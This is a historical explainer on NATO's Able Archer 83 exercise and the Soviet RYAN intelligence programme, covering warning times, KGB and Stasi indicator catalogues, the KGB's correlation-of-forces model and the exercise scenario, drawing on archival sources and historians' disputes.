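# Able Archer 83 and the danger of over-reading warning indicators

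## Why did Soviet leaders fear a surprise attack in the early 1980s?

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise that NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, ran from 7 to 11 November 1983. Staff at headquarters and on the communications networks played through an imaginary war and rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, while few or no combat troops moved. The Soviet Union, which led the rival Warsaw Pact alliance, had spent the previous two years building RYAN, an intelligence programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Some Soviet officials may have thought the exercise was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree, sometimes sharply, about how many officials thought so and how dangerous the week was. They call the wider period of Soviet fear, or professed fear, the war scare.

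The story involves three secret services. The KGB was the Soviet civilian service, which spied abroad and policed dissent at home. Yuri Andropov ran it until 1982 and became Soviet leader that November. The GRU was Soviet military intelligence. The Stasi was the East German security service, and it worked closely with the KGB until the end of its existence (Süß and Selvage, *Cooperation between the East German Ministry for State Security (Stasi)*). Stasi files are important because the KGB has never generally opened its archives to scholars (Miles 2020, *The War Scare That Wasn't*).

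### Warning time

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, but disarming it in one blow was more plausible than that total suggests, because few of the weapons were ready to use. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (the PFIAB report, for short), describes the problem in detail. Soviet bombers were at low readiness, and crews would have needed hours or days to prepare many of them. Only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were normally at sea, and the Soviets had learned from a spy ring inside the US Navy how good the Americans were at tracking those. That left the missiles in silos, about 95 per cent of which could launch within several minutes if someone gave the order.

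The weak point in Soviet retaliation was the order to launch. Probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and in an extreme hurry the General Secretary of the Communist Party might have had to do it alone. The board judged that without the codes these men controlled, the missiles would probably have stayed in their silos. The more tightly a country centralises control of its weapons, the more it has to fear from a decapitation strike, which is a first strike against leaders and command posts meant to leave nobody who can order retaliation.

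In the 1970s Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of missiles from American soil and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of missiles from submarines. By 1983 new radars and satellites had raised those figures to about 30 minutes and a little over 15. Even with this longer warning, the board estimated, the leaders would in most circumstances have had at most ten minutes to confer, agree and issue commands, probably while on their way to a bunker. A weapon that arrived in eight minutes would leave no time for this. To regain that time, the leaders would have to detect the enemy's preparations before the launch.

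Early warning could also have been used for pre-emption, which means striking first because one believes the other side is about to strike. Soviet military writers consistently held that whoever launched massed nuclear strikes first would have the advantage. In Soviet exercises, the war in Europe regularly turned nuclear when Soviet forces pre-empted a NATO strike they believed was imminent. In a February 1983 cable, KGB headquarters justified RYAN by the need for time to take "retaliatory measures". The CIA historian Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, doubts that retaliation was the purpose. He notes that headquarters insisted on learning of an attack at a very early stage, and infers that the high command meant to destroy new American missiles in West Germany before they could be launched. The documentary evidence for this inference is thin, though the exercises are consistent with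 it. If he is right, a mistaken warning could have started a war.

### 1941, the new missiles and the American fleet

The men who ran the Soviet Union in 1983 had lived through the German invasion of 22 June 1941. Some three million soldiers attacked after Stalin had disregarded repeated warnings, and the Soviet air force lost much of its strength on the ground in the first days. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister in 1983, had become Stalin's commissar for armaments less than two weeks before the invasion. Fischer counts the memory of 1941 among the influences on RYAN, and a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked on it with the KGB recalled that his Soviet counterparts were obsessed with the parallel between 1941 and 1983. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, wrote in a 1982 book that surprise had played a certain role in the Second World War and was now becoming a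 factor of the greatest strategic importance.

Soviet fears focused on late 1983, when NATO was due to begin stationing nearly 600 new American missiles, known as the Euromissiles, in Western Europe. NATO had decided on the deployment in 1979 in response to the SS-20 missiles that the Soviet Union had aimed at the region. Most of the new weapons were cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft with a range of roughly 2,500 kilometres. They flew low and were hard for radar to detect, but they moved at about the speed of an airliner and would have needed hours to reach Moscow. The Pershing II ballistic missile caused most of the alarm because it was fast and accurate enough to destroy a command bunker.

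It may not have been able to reach Moscow at all. In the PFIAB report its range is 1,800 kilometres, which falls short of the city from the planned sites in West Germany. Warsaw Pact sources credited it with 2,500 kilometres, an accuracy of 30 metres and a warhead that could burrow into the earth. The flight times vary just as much. The KGB cable of February 1983 has 4 to 6 minutes to long-range targets in the Soviet Union, and Fischer writes that Western estimates used the same numbers. The board thought that Soviet planners reckoned on about 8 minutes' warning for Moscow, while an article in a CIA journal has a flight time of under 10. The claim of 5 to 6 minutes to Moscow still circulates, for instance in The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*

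The lowest flight times are hard to reconcile with ballistics. A missile that travels a distance R on the arc requiring the least energy stays up for roughly √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration of gravity. For 1,800 kilometres, that is about ten minutes. A flatter path is quicker but reduces the missile's range. So the Soviet fear probably rested partly on a mistaken understanding of the weapon. The mistake made little practical difference to planners who believed it, since they had to assume that the missile could reach the bunkers around Moscow.

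The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983, was a planned shield of ground- and space-based weapons that would shoot down incoming missiles. Reagan presented it as protection, but Andropov called it a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. The reasoning was that a leaky shield, though useless against the whole Soviet arsenal, might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. The plan was also a reminder that the Soviet Union lagged in technology. Days after the announcement, Ogarkov told an American journalist in private that the Soviet Union could not match American arms for a generation or two, and that his ministry did not have a computer in every office.

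From mid-February 1981, US forces probed Soviet borders. Bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on, and squadrons flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment, sometimes several times a week and then not at all for weeks. In August and September 1981, a fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships used radio silence and false radar signals to enter the waters north of Britain undetected. Four of the ships then spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula, a centre of Soviet naval power. These operations showed Soviet commanders that their warning systems had large gaps.

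Fischer suggests that the probes helped to set off RYAN, which Andropov announced to KGB officers in May 1981. The timing fits, but he has little other evidence. Andropov was also worried before the probes began. Markus Wolf, who headed the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, remembered him talking sombrely of nuclear war as a real threat in February 1980, when Jimmy Carter was still president.

### From March to November 1983

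Relations then got worse quickly:

- 8 March: Reagan, speaking to evangelical Christians in Florida, called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".
- 23 March: Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. Four days later Andropov accused him in the newspaper *Pravda* of inventing new plans to unleash and win a nuclear war.
- April and May: forty ships of the US Pacific Fleet exercised in the north-west Pacific, some within 720 kilometres of the Kamchatka Peninsula, and navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island.
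- 1 September: a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard.
- 26 September: a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not happened.
- 29 September: Soviet newspapers printed a declaration by Andropov that recent events had "completely" dispelled any illusion that American policy might improve.
- 25 October: US troops landed on the Caribbean island of Grenada, where a communist-led faction had overthrown and executed the prime minister. Many officials in the East, Miles writes, now questioned what they had assumed about American restraint.
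- 7 November: Able Archer 83 began, with the first of the new missiles due in Europe within weeks.

Soviet forces acted on a mistaken reading of a threat when they shot down the airliner. The Boeing 747 had strayed hundreds of kilometres off course on its way to Seoul and crossed Kamchatka, where the Soviet Union had nuclear bases, and then the island of Sakhalin. Local air defence crews had been on alert since the spring. According to a Soviet protest, American planes had flown some 32 kilometres into Soviet airspace during the Pacific exercise and stayed for up to 20 minutes, and senior officers had lost their posts over it. American reconnaissance planes also routinely flew a path similar to the airliner's, so the crews had good reason to expect a spy plane and took the airliner for one.

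The Stasi's *Note about the Talks of Comrade Minister [Erich Mielke]* (1983) records a private account that Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, gave eighteen days later to Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi. Kryuchkov said that nobody had known the plane was civilian and that Soviet forces would not have fired if they had. He also repeated claims about tracer bullets and unlit navigation lights that the Soviet pilot retracted in 1991, so he was not wholly frank even with an ally. His admission that they had failed to identify an airliner is more believable because it was embarrassing. Mielke did not like it and said that surprise of this kind could lead to a war.

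The Reagan administration denounced the Soviet downing of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 as deliberate mass murder, although by the next day the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had concluded that the Soviets probably did not know what they were attacking. Soviet leaders took the American campaign that followed as further evidence of a plot.

Andropov had the most authority to respond to an attack, which might come with eight minutes' warning, but he was gravely ill by the week of Able Archer. He had diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. His kidneys had failed in late September, and he died on 9 February 1984. Ogarkov had already hinted in print that he doubted whether the ageing leadership could make nuclear decisions in a crisis.

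### What Andropov said

Andropov's recorded views on whether the United States would start a war are inconsistent. In May 1981 he told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. But when he met Mielke in Moscow on 11 July, he said that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war," according to the Stasi's note of the meeting (1981). He said the Americans were not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them. They wanted enough military superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without fighting. He said this was perhaps only his subjective opinion and added, "Maybe I am wrong." In the same conversation he said that the two sides had parity in missiles and that political and ideological subversion was the main method of the struggle.

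As Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov both sought dialogue with the United States and warned of war. In November 1982 he told Vice President George H. W. Bush that he wanted a businesslike dialogue. In June 1983 he warned Averell Harriman, a former US ambassador to Moscow, that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil intent. He issued a bitter declaration that September.

Miles takes the remark to Mielke as a sign that Andropov thought American leaders understood the risks of war. It is probably the most revealing of these statements, because Andropov was talking privately to a longtime ally, whereas he had reason to frighten his KGB officers into working harder and to sound sensible to American visitors. But he said it in 1981, before the Strategic Defense Initiative was announced and the airliner was shot down, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in November 1983. It is also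 consistent with ordering a vast effort to watch for an attack, since he could have thought an attack unlikely and still wanted early warning of one that might destroy the country.

### Indicators and the two ways to be wrong

An indicator is an observable event that someone takes as a sign that an adversary, or a system, is moving towards a feared act. A shopkeeper worried about theft, for example, might treat a heavy coat in July as an indicator. If she stops a customer who is wearing a coat only because he feels cold, she has raised a false alarm, a warning of something that is not happening. If a thief in a T-shirt steals a bottle while she is watching the coats, the result is a missed warning, a failure to warn of something that is happening.

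A shopkeeper who watches for heavy coats to spot shoplifters can catch more thieves only by stopping more honest customers. If she stops only people in the most absurd coats, she insults fewer customers but loses more bottles. Her choice depends on which mistake she fears more. Soviet leaders had lived through the missed warning of the German invasion in June 1941, and people with that memory will tolerate many false alarms.

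## How was RYAN supposed to detect an attack?

RYAN rested on the assumption that no government can prepare a nuclear attack without disturbing its own routines. Officials work late, officers lose their leave, hospitals collect blood, and an observer who knows what is normal can notice the change. Mielke (1985), in *At the Enlarged Collegium Meeting on 7 June 1985*, told the heads of the Stasi's departments that even an enemy seeking complete surprise would face constraints. It would have to stock up on strategic goods, for example, and its bankers might behave oddly, or the families of its politicians and generals might leave for safer parts of the world.

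The KGB watched for such signs only as a second choice. It would rather have learned of the decision itself, from an agent near the people making it or from a stolen document. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, explained this to the Stasi in Berlin in August 1984. According to *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), he said that the services must use the list of indicators where they could not get such documents. They had good agents at NATO headquarters but apparently none who would be present when an American president decided on war, so RYAN's indicators came to include the cars parked outside the White House.

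### From research project to standing assignment

RYAN may have begun in 1979, although most accounts start with Andropov's announcement to KGB officers in May 1981. According to Colom Piella's *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (2024), the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate asked a research institute in 1979 for new methods of early warning. He cites an East German defence ministry paper of February 1983 that describes RYAN as a scientific project of several years to find out whether computers could help analyse intelligence. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a commentary on the Stasi files by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, also describes the institute as at work in 1979. If the 1979 date is right, the work started under President Carter and cannot have begun as a response to Reagan.

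At the May 1981 conference, Andropov acted on the research by making strategic military intelligence the KGB's top priority. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB had always reported on American political intentions, but nobody had told it to collect this kind of military information before. Andropov gave a special institute inside the KGB until November 1981 to define the task, draw up a plan and have the first requirements ready for KGB stations abroad. Its staff asked for more time but did not get it. Some officers in the field reportedly blamed the deadline for poorly conceived requirements.

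Andropov was also concerned about surprises other than an attack. A KGB officer later told the East Germans that the conference had demanded there be no surprises of any kind, including in espionage, terrorism, the economy, morale and even the construction industry.

Andropov also pressured his allies. He approached the Czechoslovak interior minister early in 1981, found the response disappointing and went to Prague to complain. The minister then gave his party's leaders an emotional account of the danger, and the Czechoslovak service ordered its stations to collect information in five areas: politics, economics, military affairs, science and technology, and civil defence.

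From 17 to 21 May 1982, the heads of the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services met in Moscow. Their recommendations became the basis for East German work on early warning, according to the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986). Colom Piella found no mention of RYAN in the records of these conferences, and he dates its first appearance in the German files to a KGB-Stasi meeting of January 1983. But Shapkin treated the 1982 meeting as part of RYAN's history, so the intelligence chiefs probably discussed the subject without using the name.

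The Stasi had doubts from the start. In January 1983 its officers prepared questions for the KGB about why the programme dealt only with a surprise missile attack and left out other ways a war in Europe might begin. On 9 February 1983 Viktor Chebrikov, the new chairman of the KGB, told Mielke that the work on indicators was definitely not finished. Mielke raised the omission repeatedly over the next few years, without success.

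### The instructions to London

Eight days later, KGB headquarters sent its London station the cable about "retaliatory measures", headed "Permanent operational assignment to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear missile attack". It ordered the station to work systematically to uncover any plans for such an attack and to watch continually for signs of a decision to use nuclear weapons or of immediate preparations to do so.

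Officers received seven immediate tasks and thirteen "prospective" ones. They had to find out where British leaders might shelter or be evacuated to, and how much blood the blood banks held. They also had to watch places where nuclear decisions were made or nuclear weapons were stored, the decision-makers, lines of communication, heads of churches and banks, the security services and military installations.

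Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had secretly worked for British intelligence, made this telegram public in 1991 in a book with the historian Christopher Andrew. According to Gordievsky, every station chief in the West, in Japan and in some Third World countries got a similar directive, addressed to him by name and marked "strictly personal". Unredacted, a blog on declassified documents, points out that this evidence is weak in one respect, because the book reproduces only the first page in facsimile and gives the rest only in English translation. But KGB annual reports and Czechoslovak, Bulgarian and East German files support the general account. The East German record of a talk in October 1983 also confirms that the KGB had asked its stations to report on signs of tension every two weeks.

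A second telegram, in March 1983, told stations to use every available agent and recruit new helpers. It warned that the United States might disguise its preparations as an exercise.

If the KGB was still deciding what its indicators were when it sent these orders, headquarters may have wanted data to build and test them, as Colom Piella suggests. Several of the tasks fit this explanation. Officers needed to know the usual level of blood stocks to recognize a sudden rise, and a list of likely shelters would be compiled long before anyone moved into them. The Stasi later called it a proven axiom that analysts could judge unusual events only against a normal situation they had monitored continuously. But the telegram also demanded a continual watch for a decision to attack, so a London officer had good reason to think that the alert had already begun.

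The programme was in some disorder. On 3 October 1983 Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the institute had filled seven binders with possible indicators. The KGB had not yet decided how to select and weight them, where to process the reports or who would lead the work. He added that even the Americans had not finished such a system. On 7 November, the day Able Archer began, a Stasi general circulated a summary of talks with Kryuchkov, which is one reason historians dispute whether RYAN was working at all that week.

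### The reorganisation of 1984

In July 1984, a special commission under Chebrikov set up a permanent division for RYAN in the information department of KGB foreign intelligence. The division was to lead work on RYAN for the whole KGB. Wolf recorded that the KGB had earmarked 300 posts for RYAN and reserved 50 of them, for the time being, for the new division. Fischer and Jones both took their figures from Wolf's note but misreport them. Fischer assigns all 300 posts to the division and says 50 were already filled, while Jones writes of a division of 50 officers, though Wolf described the 50 posts only as reserved.

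Jones also wonders whether the KGB created the division because RYAN had produced false alerts during Able Archer. This is possible given the timing, but there is no known documentary evidence of a connection, and the decisions Kryuchkov listed as not yet made would have been enough reason to create the division.

Shapkin and two KGB experts came to Berlin from 14 to 18 August to explain the new arrangements. Shapkin was more sceptical of the indicators than the programme's reputation would suggest. He pointed out that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a president who decided on a surprise attack would not need to take every measure on the list, and many of the signs might never appear. He wanted the list to contain only measures that were essential to an attack. He also warned that the services could be deceived by the sheer number of enemy measures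 and of indicators pointing to them. He said military intelligence should track the readiness of Western forces while the KGB and the Stasi concentrated on the political decision.

Later accounts have made too much of two phrases in Wolf's note. The demand for "clear-headedness about the entire RYAN complex", which Unredacted and Jones both quote as a sign of unease about the programme, appears in a passage on training the new division's staff and probably means that they should understand their subject. Both also treat a sentence about constantly assessing whether events "actually constitute a crisis" as Wolf's own worry, but it comes from a description of what one section of the KGB division would do. Shapkin was plainly worried about misleading indicators, but the note mostly records officials trying to make the system work.

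They were also trying to computerise it. The KGB wanted equipment that could transmit and evaluate reports in real time, and it had revised its research and procurement plans to get it. Shapkin looked over the Stasi's own computers and remarked that, in Soviet experience, projects without a realistic blueprint risked never being carried out. (Jones reads this as an East German sneer at Soviet computing, though in the note the advice is Shapkin's.)

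### What the catalogue contained

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), the catalogue that the Stasi received that summer, covers five areas. Each area has three levels of entries, linked by a shared numbering. The top level lists tasks, or what the services needed to find out. Each task has main indicators, and most of these have special indicators, which are usually things that somebody could see or hear.

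Task 1 in the political area, for instance, is to uncover a decision to attack as it is being prepared and made. One main indicator (1.1) is an extraordinary meeting of the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, or of special crisis groups. One special indicator of such a meeting (1.1.6) is a large number of official cars parked at the White House. An observer could see the cars, and an analyst could infer the meeting from them and, with more difficulty, the decision from the meeting.

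The catalogue has 57 main indicators and 197 special ones:

| Area | Tasks | Main indicators | Special indicators | An example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 5 | 16 | 53 | Former presidents arrive in Washington |
| Military | 3 | 10 | 60 | Two or three missile submarines leave Holy Loch, the American base in Scotland |
| Intelligence services | 2 | 10 | 47 | The United States cancels the licences of radio amateurs |
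| Civil defence | 5 | 12 | 23 | The largest museums close, perhaps on the pretext of repairs |
| Economic | 3 | 9 | 14 | Mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat |
| Total | 18 | 57 | 197 | |

Much of the political list concerns the habits of officials. Its warning signs include several officials unexpectedly leaving a dinner or ball at the same time, or coming home early from holiday. Others are the president meeting journalists less often and police appearing on roofs near the White House.

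The entries on NATO are much more exact. Ten special indicators follow the alliance's procedure for nuclear consultation. NATO's situation room at Evere in Brussels and its national counterparts start working around the clock, and the main military headquarters take on extra staff. The Secretary General announces alert condition "Bravo" or "Charlie". The alliance's political and military committees meet jointly. Commanders who have decided to ask for nuclear weapons send an urgent "Whisky" message to the political committees and the member governments. More staff join the unit that deals with nuclear questions, and finally the request itself reaches headquarters. Fischer attributes this detail to the agents whom the KGB and the Stasi had inside NATO. NATO would have used the same procedures in a defensive war, but the two services simply declared that crisis management could be used to attack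 as well as to warn.

In the military area, observers had to look for nuclear warheads coming out of storage, Pershing batteries moving to their operating areas, maintenance crews leaving missile silos, and tugs towing out to sea any ships that could not be repaired in time. The section on intelligence services lists Western spies trying to find out exactly where Soviet leaders were, Western governments expelling Soviet staff and refusing visas, and Western observers suddenly leaving Warsaw Pact exercises.

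Six entries in the civil defence area concern blood. They include a mass donation campaign, appeals on radio and television, collections in suburbs and rural areas as well as big cities, and the dispersal of blood banks to safer places. The list also gives street addresses, some with room numbers, for three offices of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Entries in the economic area include banks moving their assets to Switzerland, the Scandinavian airline SAS handing aircraft to allied air forces, and the telephone company AT&T moving its headquarters into an underground shelter in New Jersey.

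The indicators also accounted for exercises, but inconsistently. One entry counts unusual activity at NATO's military headquarters as a warning sign only if no large command exercise explains it. Another lists troops staying in garrisons or training areas "under the pretext to conduct exercises" as a sign of attack.

Fischer thinks that indicators such as the slaughter of livestock reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would prepare for war, and that the institute was reusing the lessons of 1941. He calls the scheme anachronistic, better suited to an age when countries needed weeks to mobilise. Jones found the full catalogue more rational than the shorter list that Gordievsky published. He notes that RYAN's watchers had identified two aircraft from which an American president could run the government during a nuclear war. Both views have some merit, since the same document lists a request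 to use nuclear weapons and a closed museum, and the KGB neither weighted nor ranked them.

### How a sign became a report

KGB officers abroad did not receive this list. According to Wolf, headquarters gave them tasks derived from it, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language".

Suppose an officer under diplomatic cover in Washington drove past the White House one evening in late 1984 and saw an unusual number of official cars. He would have had about five pages explaining RYAN, one or two fairly general tasks in each of the five areas, and rules on what to report at once and what to keep for his monthly report. These papers might not have mentioned cars, so he would have had to decide for himself whether the sight was worth reporting.

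His report, under his code word and number, would have gone straight to the head of KGB foreign intelligence, with a copy to the department that ran him. Evaluators would have removed anything that could identify a source and passed the information to the RYAN division, which was to have four sections. One would keep watch round the clock and needed about 15 people to staff its two-person, 24-hour shifts. The others would monitor the indicators and update the list, judge whether a crisis was under way or developing, and coordinate the work with Chebrikov's commission. The head of the division was also to be the commission's secretary, so an alarming report could reach the chairman of the KGB in few steps.

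It is unclear what would have happened after that, because nobody has found a rule for how many indicators, or which ones, would justify warning the Soviet leadership that an attack was coming.

Slow communication with agents was a problem throughout. The KGB and the Stasi had usually relied on secret meetings or dead drops, hiding places where one person leaves a message for another to collect. Both methods were safe but too slow for a warning of nuclear war. Shapkin brought the Stasi a new device called RITM for encrypted contact with selected agents. Mielke told his department heads in 1985 that their best-placed informants needed a way to communicate instantly.

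By 1986 the East Germans had a written procedure for reporting warning signs. A Stasi unit with urgent news sent an "instant message", labelled "Message on 1/85", to the situation room of the foreign intelligence arm, preferably after a telephone call. Less urgent news went through the usual channels. The situation room's staff exchanged reports with Moscow through the KGB's office in East Germany. As a rule the Stasi used only reliable, tested informants for this work and largely hid its purpose from them.

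### The East German audit

According to Fischer's monograph for the CIA (1997), the KGB relied heavily on East German foreign and military intelligence to meet RYAN's requirements. But the Stasi began systematic collection late. Mielke's Order 1/85, dated 15 February 1985, replaced a 1968 order on early warning and committed the whole ministry to the task. The foreign intelligence arm created a unit for it in April 1985 and was due to have a round-the-clock situation room by early November. It took until the end of January 1986 for every Stasi unit with a role in the scheme to join.

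On 23 April 1986 the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm reported that 226 of the 292 indicators in its catalogue, or 77 per cent, were covered, "though to varying degree". Fischer finds it unclear whether "covered" means that someone was watching for the sign or had checked and found nothing. The first is more likely, because in the same report the Stasi proposed to list the places it needed to monitor and how it covered each of them. This suggests that a covered indicator was one for which it had a source.

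The 66 gaps were in important areas. The Stasi wanted more effort on the political and military leadership, and it admitted that it had no reliable way to monitor the enemy's strategic nuclear forces, which would carry out the attack RYAN was meant to detect. So far it had tried to collect as many indicators as possible. It had not yet identified the "key indicators", those that pointed most clearly to an attack, but planned to work on this that year.

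It proposed further indicators, including extra vaccine production, prominent people missing trips they had booked, and tour groups cancelling holidays. Some covered a change in either direction, such as more or less transit traffic between West Germany and West Berlin. Another was Western intelligence services trying to keep to their usual routine when events should have made them busier.

Historians disagree about whether the catalogue with 292 entries was the KGB's or the Stasi's. In the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, Schaefer attributes the number to the KGB catalogue and Fischer to the Stasi's. Fischer is almost certainly right. The KGB catalogue of 1984 has 254 main and special indicators and 18 tasks, which makes 272 entries, and the few errors in its numbering are too small to explain the difference. The Stasi had a separate catalogue, which it decided in August 1984 to revise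 in strict conformity with the Soviet one, and it used the figure 292 when describing its own work.

The Stasi probably settled on the number 292 in late 1984 or 1985. It planned to review its catalogue in October 1984, and in June 1985 Mielke described the catalogue as still to be issued with the instructions for his order. The number first appears in the audit of April 1986. Applying it to RYAN in November 1983 would therefore be a mistake, since the KGB then had seven binders and no agreed way of choosing from them.

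### How the programme ended

In November 1986, Mielke was still asking Chebrikov for a meeting on how to develop the system (*East German Minister of State Security Mielke to KGB Chairman Viktor Chebrikov*, 1986). Chebrikov agreed in December. A plan for the talks survives from January 1987, but no record of their outcome does.

Twenty monthly reports also survive, from August 1986 to April 1989. Colom Piella treats them as East German reports to Moscow, while the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* collection attributes them to the KGB. The KGB attribution fits better with Jones's remark that the Stasi had translated them from Russian. The reports covered NATO exercises and the readiness of American missiles at particular bases. Under the standard heading about indicators of a sudden nuclear attack, the September 1987 report discussed NATO's elimination of intermediate-range and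 tactical nuclear missiles.

Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, cancelled RYAN in November 1991, two years after the Berlin Wall fell. He called it "an atavism of the Cold War" that had been reduced to regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Wolf, who had built the East German half of RYAN, wrote in his memoirs that he had found it a burdensome waste of time.

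### The computer model of relative power

The KGB also judged the danger with a computer model of the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power between the two sides. Writers often confuse this model with the watch list. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board added to the confusion by using the name VRYAN, a variant of RYAN, for both the model and the collection of indicators.

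According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. The analysts who used it assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority, and they wanted to know how close it was to that point. The model held 40,000 weighted pieces of data on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, reportedly received results once a month.

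The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it:

Soviet score = 100 × (Soviet power ÷ American power)

The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60, though they preferred 70. They regarded 40 as the critical level. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

Because the score is a ratio, American growth alone could lower it. If Soviet power had stayed the same, a 12.5 per cent rise in American power would have reduced the score from 45 to 40. KGB analysts at first hoped that technical progress would gradually improve the Soviet position, but by early 1981, using a computer program that was already several years old, they had concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing.

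If the score dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board's report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked pre-emptively within a few weeks, but the claim's source is redacted. The board found no sign that the model was connected to any military plan, or that the Politburo had prepared any response to its results. The threshold of 40 is therefore better evidence of what KGB analysts feared than of what Soviet leaders would have done.

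These numbers should be read with some caution. The board's information about the model came from intelligence sources whose names remain secret, mostly in 1987 or later, and the board often qualified it with "reportedly". The board also tried to guess what the model would have shown about a surprise attack. American simulations suggested that the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. But the board did not have the model's data, and calculating how many missiles survive an attack is different from comparing two countries' budgets and labour forces.

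Colom Piella argues that Gordievsky confused this model with the computer system planned for RYAN, and that American intelligence repeated the mistake. He points to an interview in which an unnamed official placed the model in the defence ministry, whereas RYAN's computers were at the KGB. This part of his case is weak, because the board describes a model run by KGB staff and got much of its information from sources other than Gordievsky. He is more convincing when he separates the two tools. The model dealt with whether the United States was becoming strong enough to be tempted to attack, which could change over months or years, while the watch list dealt with whether an attack was being prepared, which might take only days. Gordievsky reported that Moscow thought the Americans could mobilise for a surprise attack in seven to ten days.

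The two may still have affected each other. In a 1988 estimate, American analysts thought the model's results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. An officer who believed the Soviet score was falling towards 40 would have had reason to take a full car park at the White House more seriously.

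## What happened during Able Archer 83?

NATO did not archive the messages its headquarters exchanged during Able Archer 83, so nobody can reconstruct the exercise hour by hour. Most of what historians know about how it unfolded comes from two documents. One is a short summary by Gregory Pedlow, the chief historian at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, who drew on files that are still secret. The other is a 17-page after-action report that the US Air Force's Seventh Air Division, based at Ramstein in West Germany, finished on 1 December 1983, less than three weeks after the exercise ended. The airmen took part as advisers on bombers and tanker aircraft, and their report reflects that role. Jones (2013) published both in *The 1983 War Scare* for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents.

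### The last exercise of the autumn

Able Archer closed Autumn Forge 83, a months-long series of more than twenty NATO exercises across Europe. In the largest, Reforger, the United States practised reinforcing its army in West Germany. American aircraft flew 16,044 soldiers across the Atlantic for Reforger, out of about 19,000 who came for the whole series. They joined Dutch, West German, British and Canadian troops in mock battles with conventional weapons. According to an Air Force magazine, some 40,000 people took part. Miles found in the East German files that Heinz Hoffmann, the East German defence minister, had told his party leader in September to expect 250,000, down from 410,000 in earlier years. Hoffmann was presumably counting every exercise in the series.

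Able Archer continued the imaginary war at headquarters, starting when commanders would have to decide about nuclear weapons. The American airlift command kept up its Autumn Forge deployment until 15 November, so some of the extra Americans were probably still in Europe during Able Archer.

NATO ran Able Archer every autumn, and the Warsaw Pact monitored it. Warsaw Pact analysts noted that the 1980 exercise simulated the start of a nuclear war, in which negotiations between the strikes always failed. The East German military compiled an intelligence report on Able Archer 81, which ran from 2 to 6 November 1981. This report casts some doubt on Jones's suggestion that Soviet intelligence knew the 1983 exercise as Autumn Forge, not Able Archer. Some Soviet officers may well have called it Autumn Forge, but their allies had been using the name "Able Archer" for at least two years.

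### The imaginary war

In the exercise, NATO was Blue and its enemy was Orange, a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact. In the scenario, published by the National Security Archive (2016), a new Soviet leadership took power in February 1983 and by March was supporting Iran, Syria and South Yemen against the United States. The Soviet economy was failing and could no longer support Eastern Europe as before, yet the Warsaw Pact's armies exercised often and its arms factories worked round the clock. In August Yugoslavia, a communist country outside the Pact, asked several NATO members for economic and military help. Orange feared that other countries would follow Yugoslavia's example, so it invaded.

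On 31 October Orange troops entered Finland, and on the next day Norway. By 4 November they had invaded West Germany. Two days later they used chemical weapons, and NATO replied in kind. All this happened only on paper, as background for the staff who began work on Monday 7 November. The exercise itself then went as follows:

- 7 November: Orange was advancing and had more troops ready to commit. NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons. His British deputy, Air Chief Marshal Sir Peter Terry, played the part.
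- 8 November: In the morning the commander asked permission for a limited nuclear strike on fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. He got it that evening.
- 9 November: Blue "fired" the weapons in the morning. Orange kept coming, and late in the day the commander asked for a second strike.
- 10 November: The political authorities agreed in the afternoon.
- 11 November: Blue carried out the second strike in the morning and the exercise ended on schedule.

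The "political authorities" were small groups of staff, called response cells, who stood in for the governments in Washington and London. The exercise's directors played the rest of NATO.

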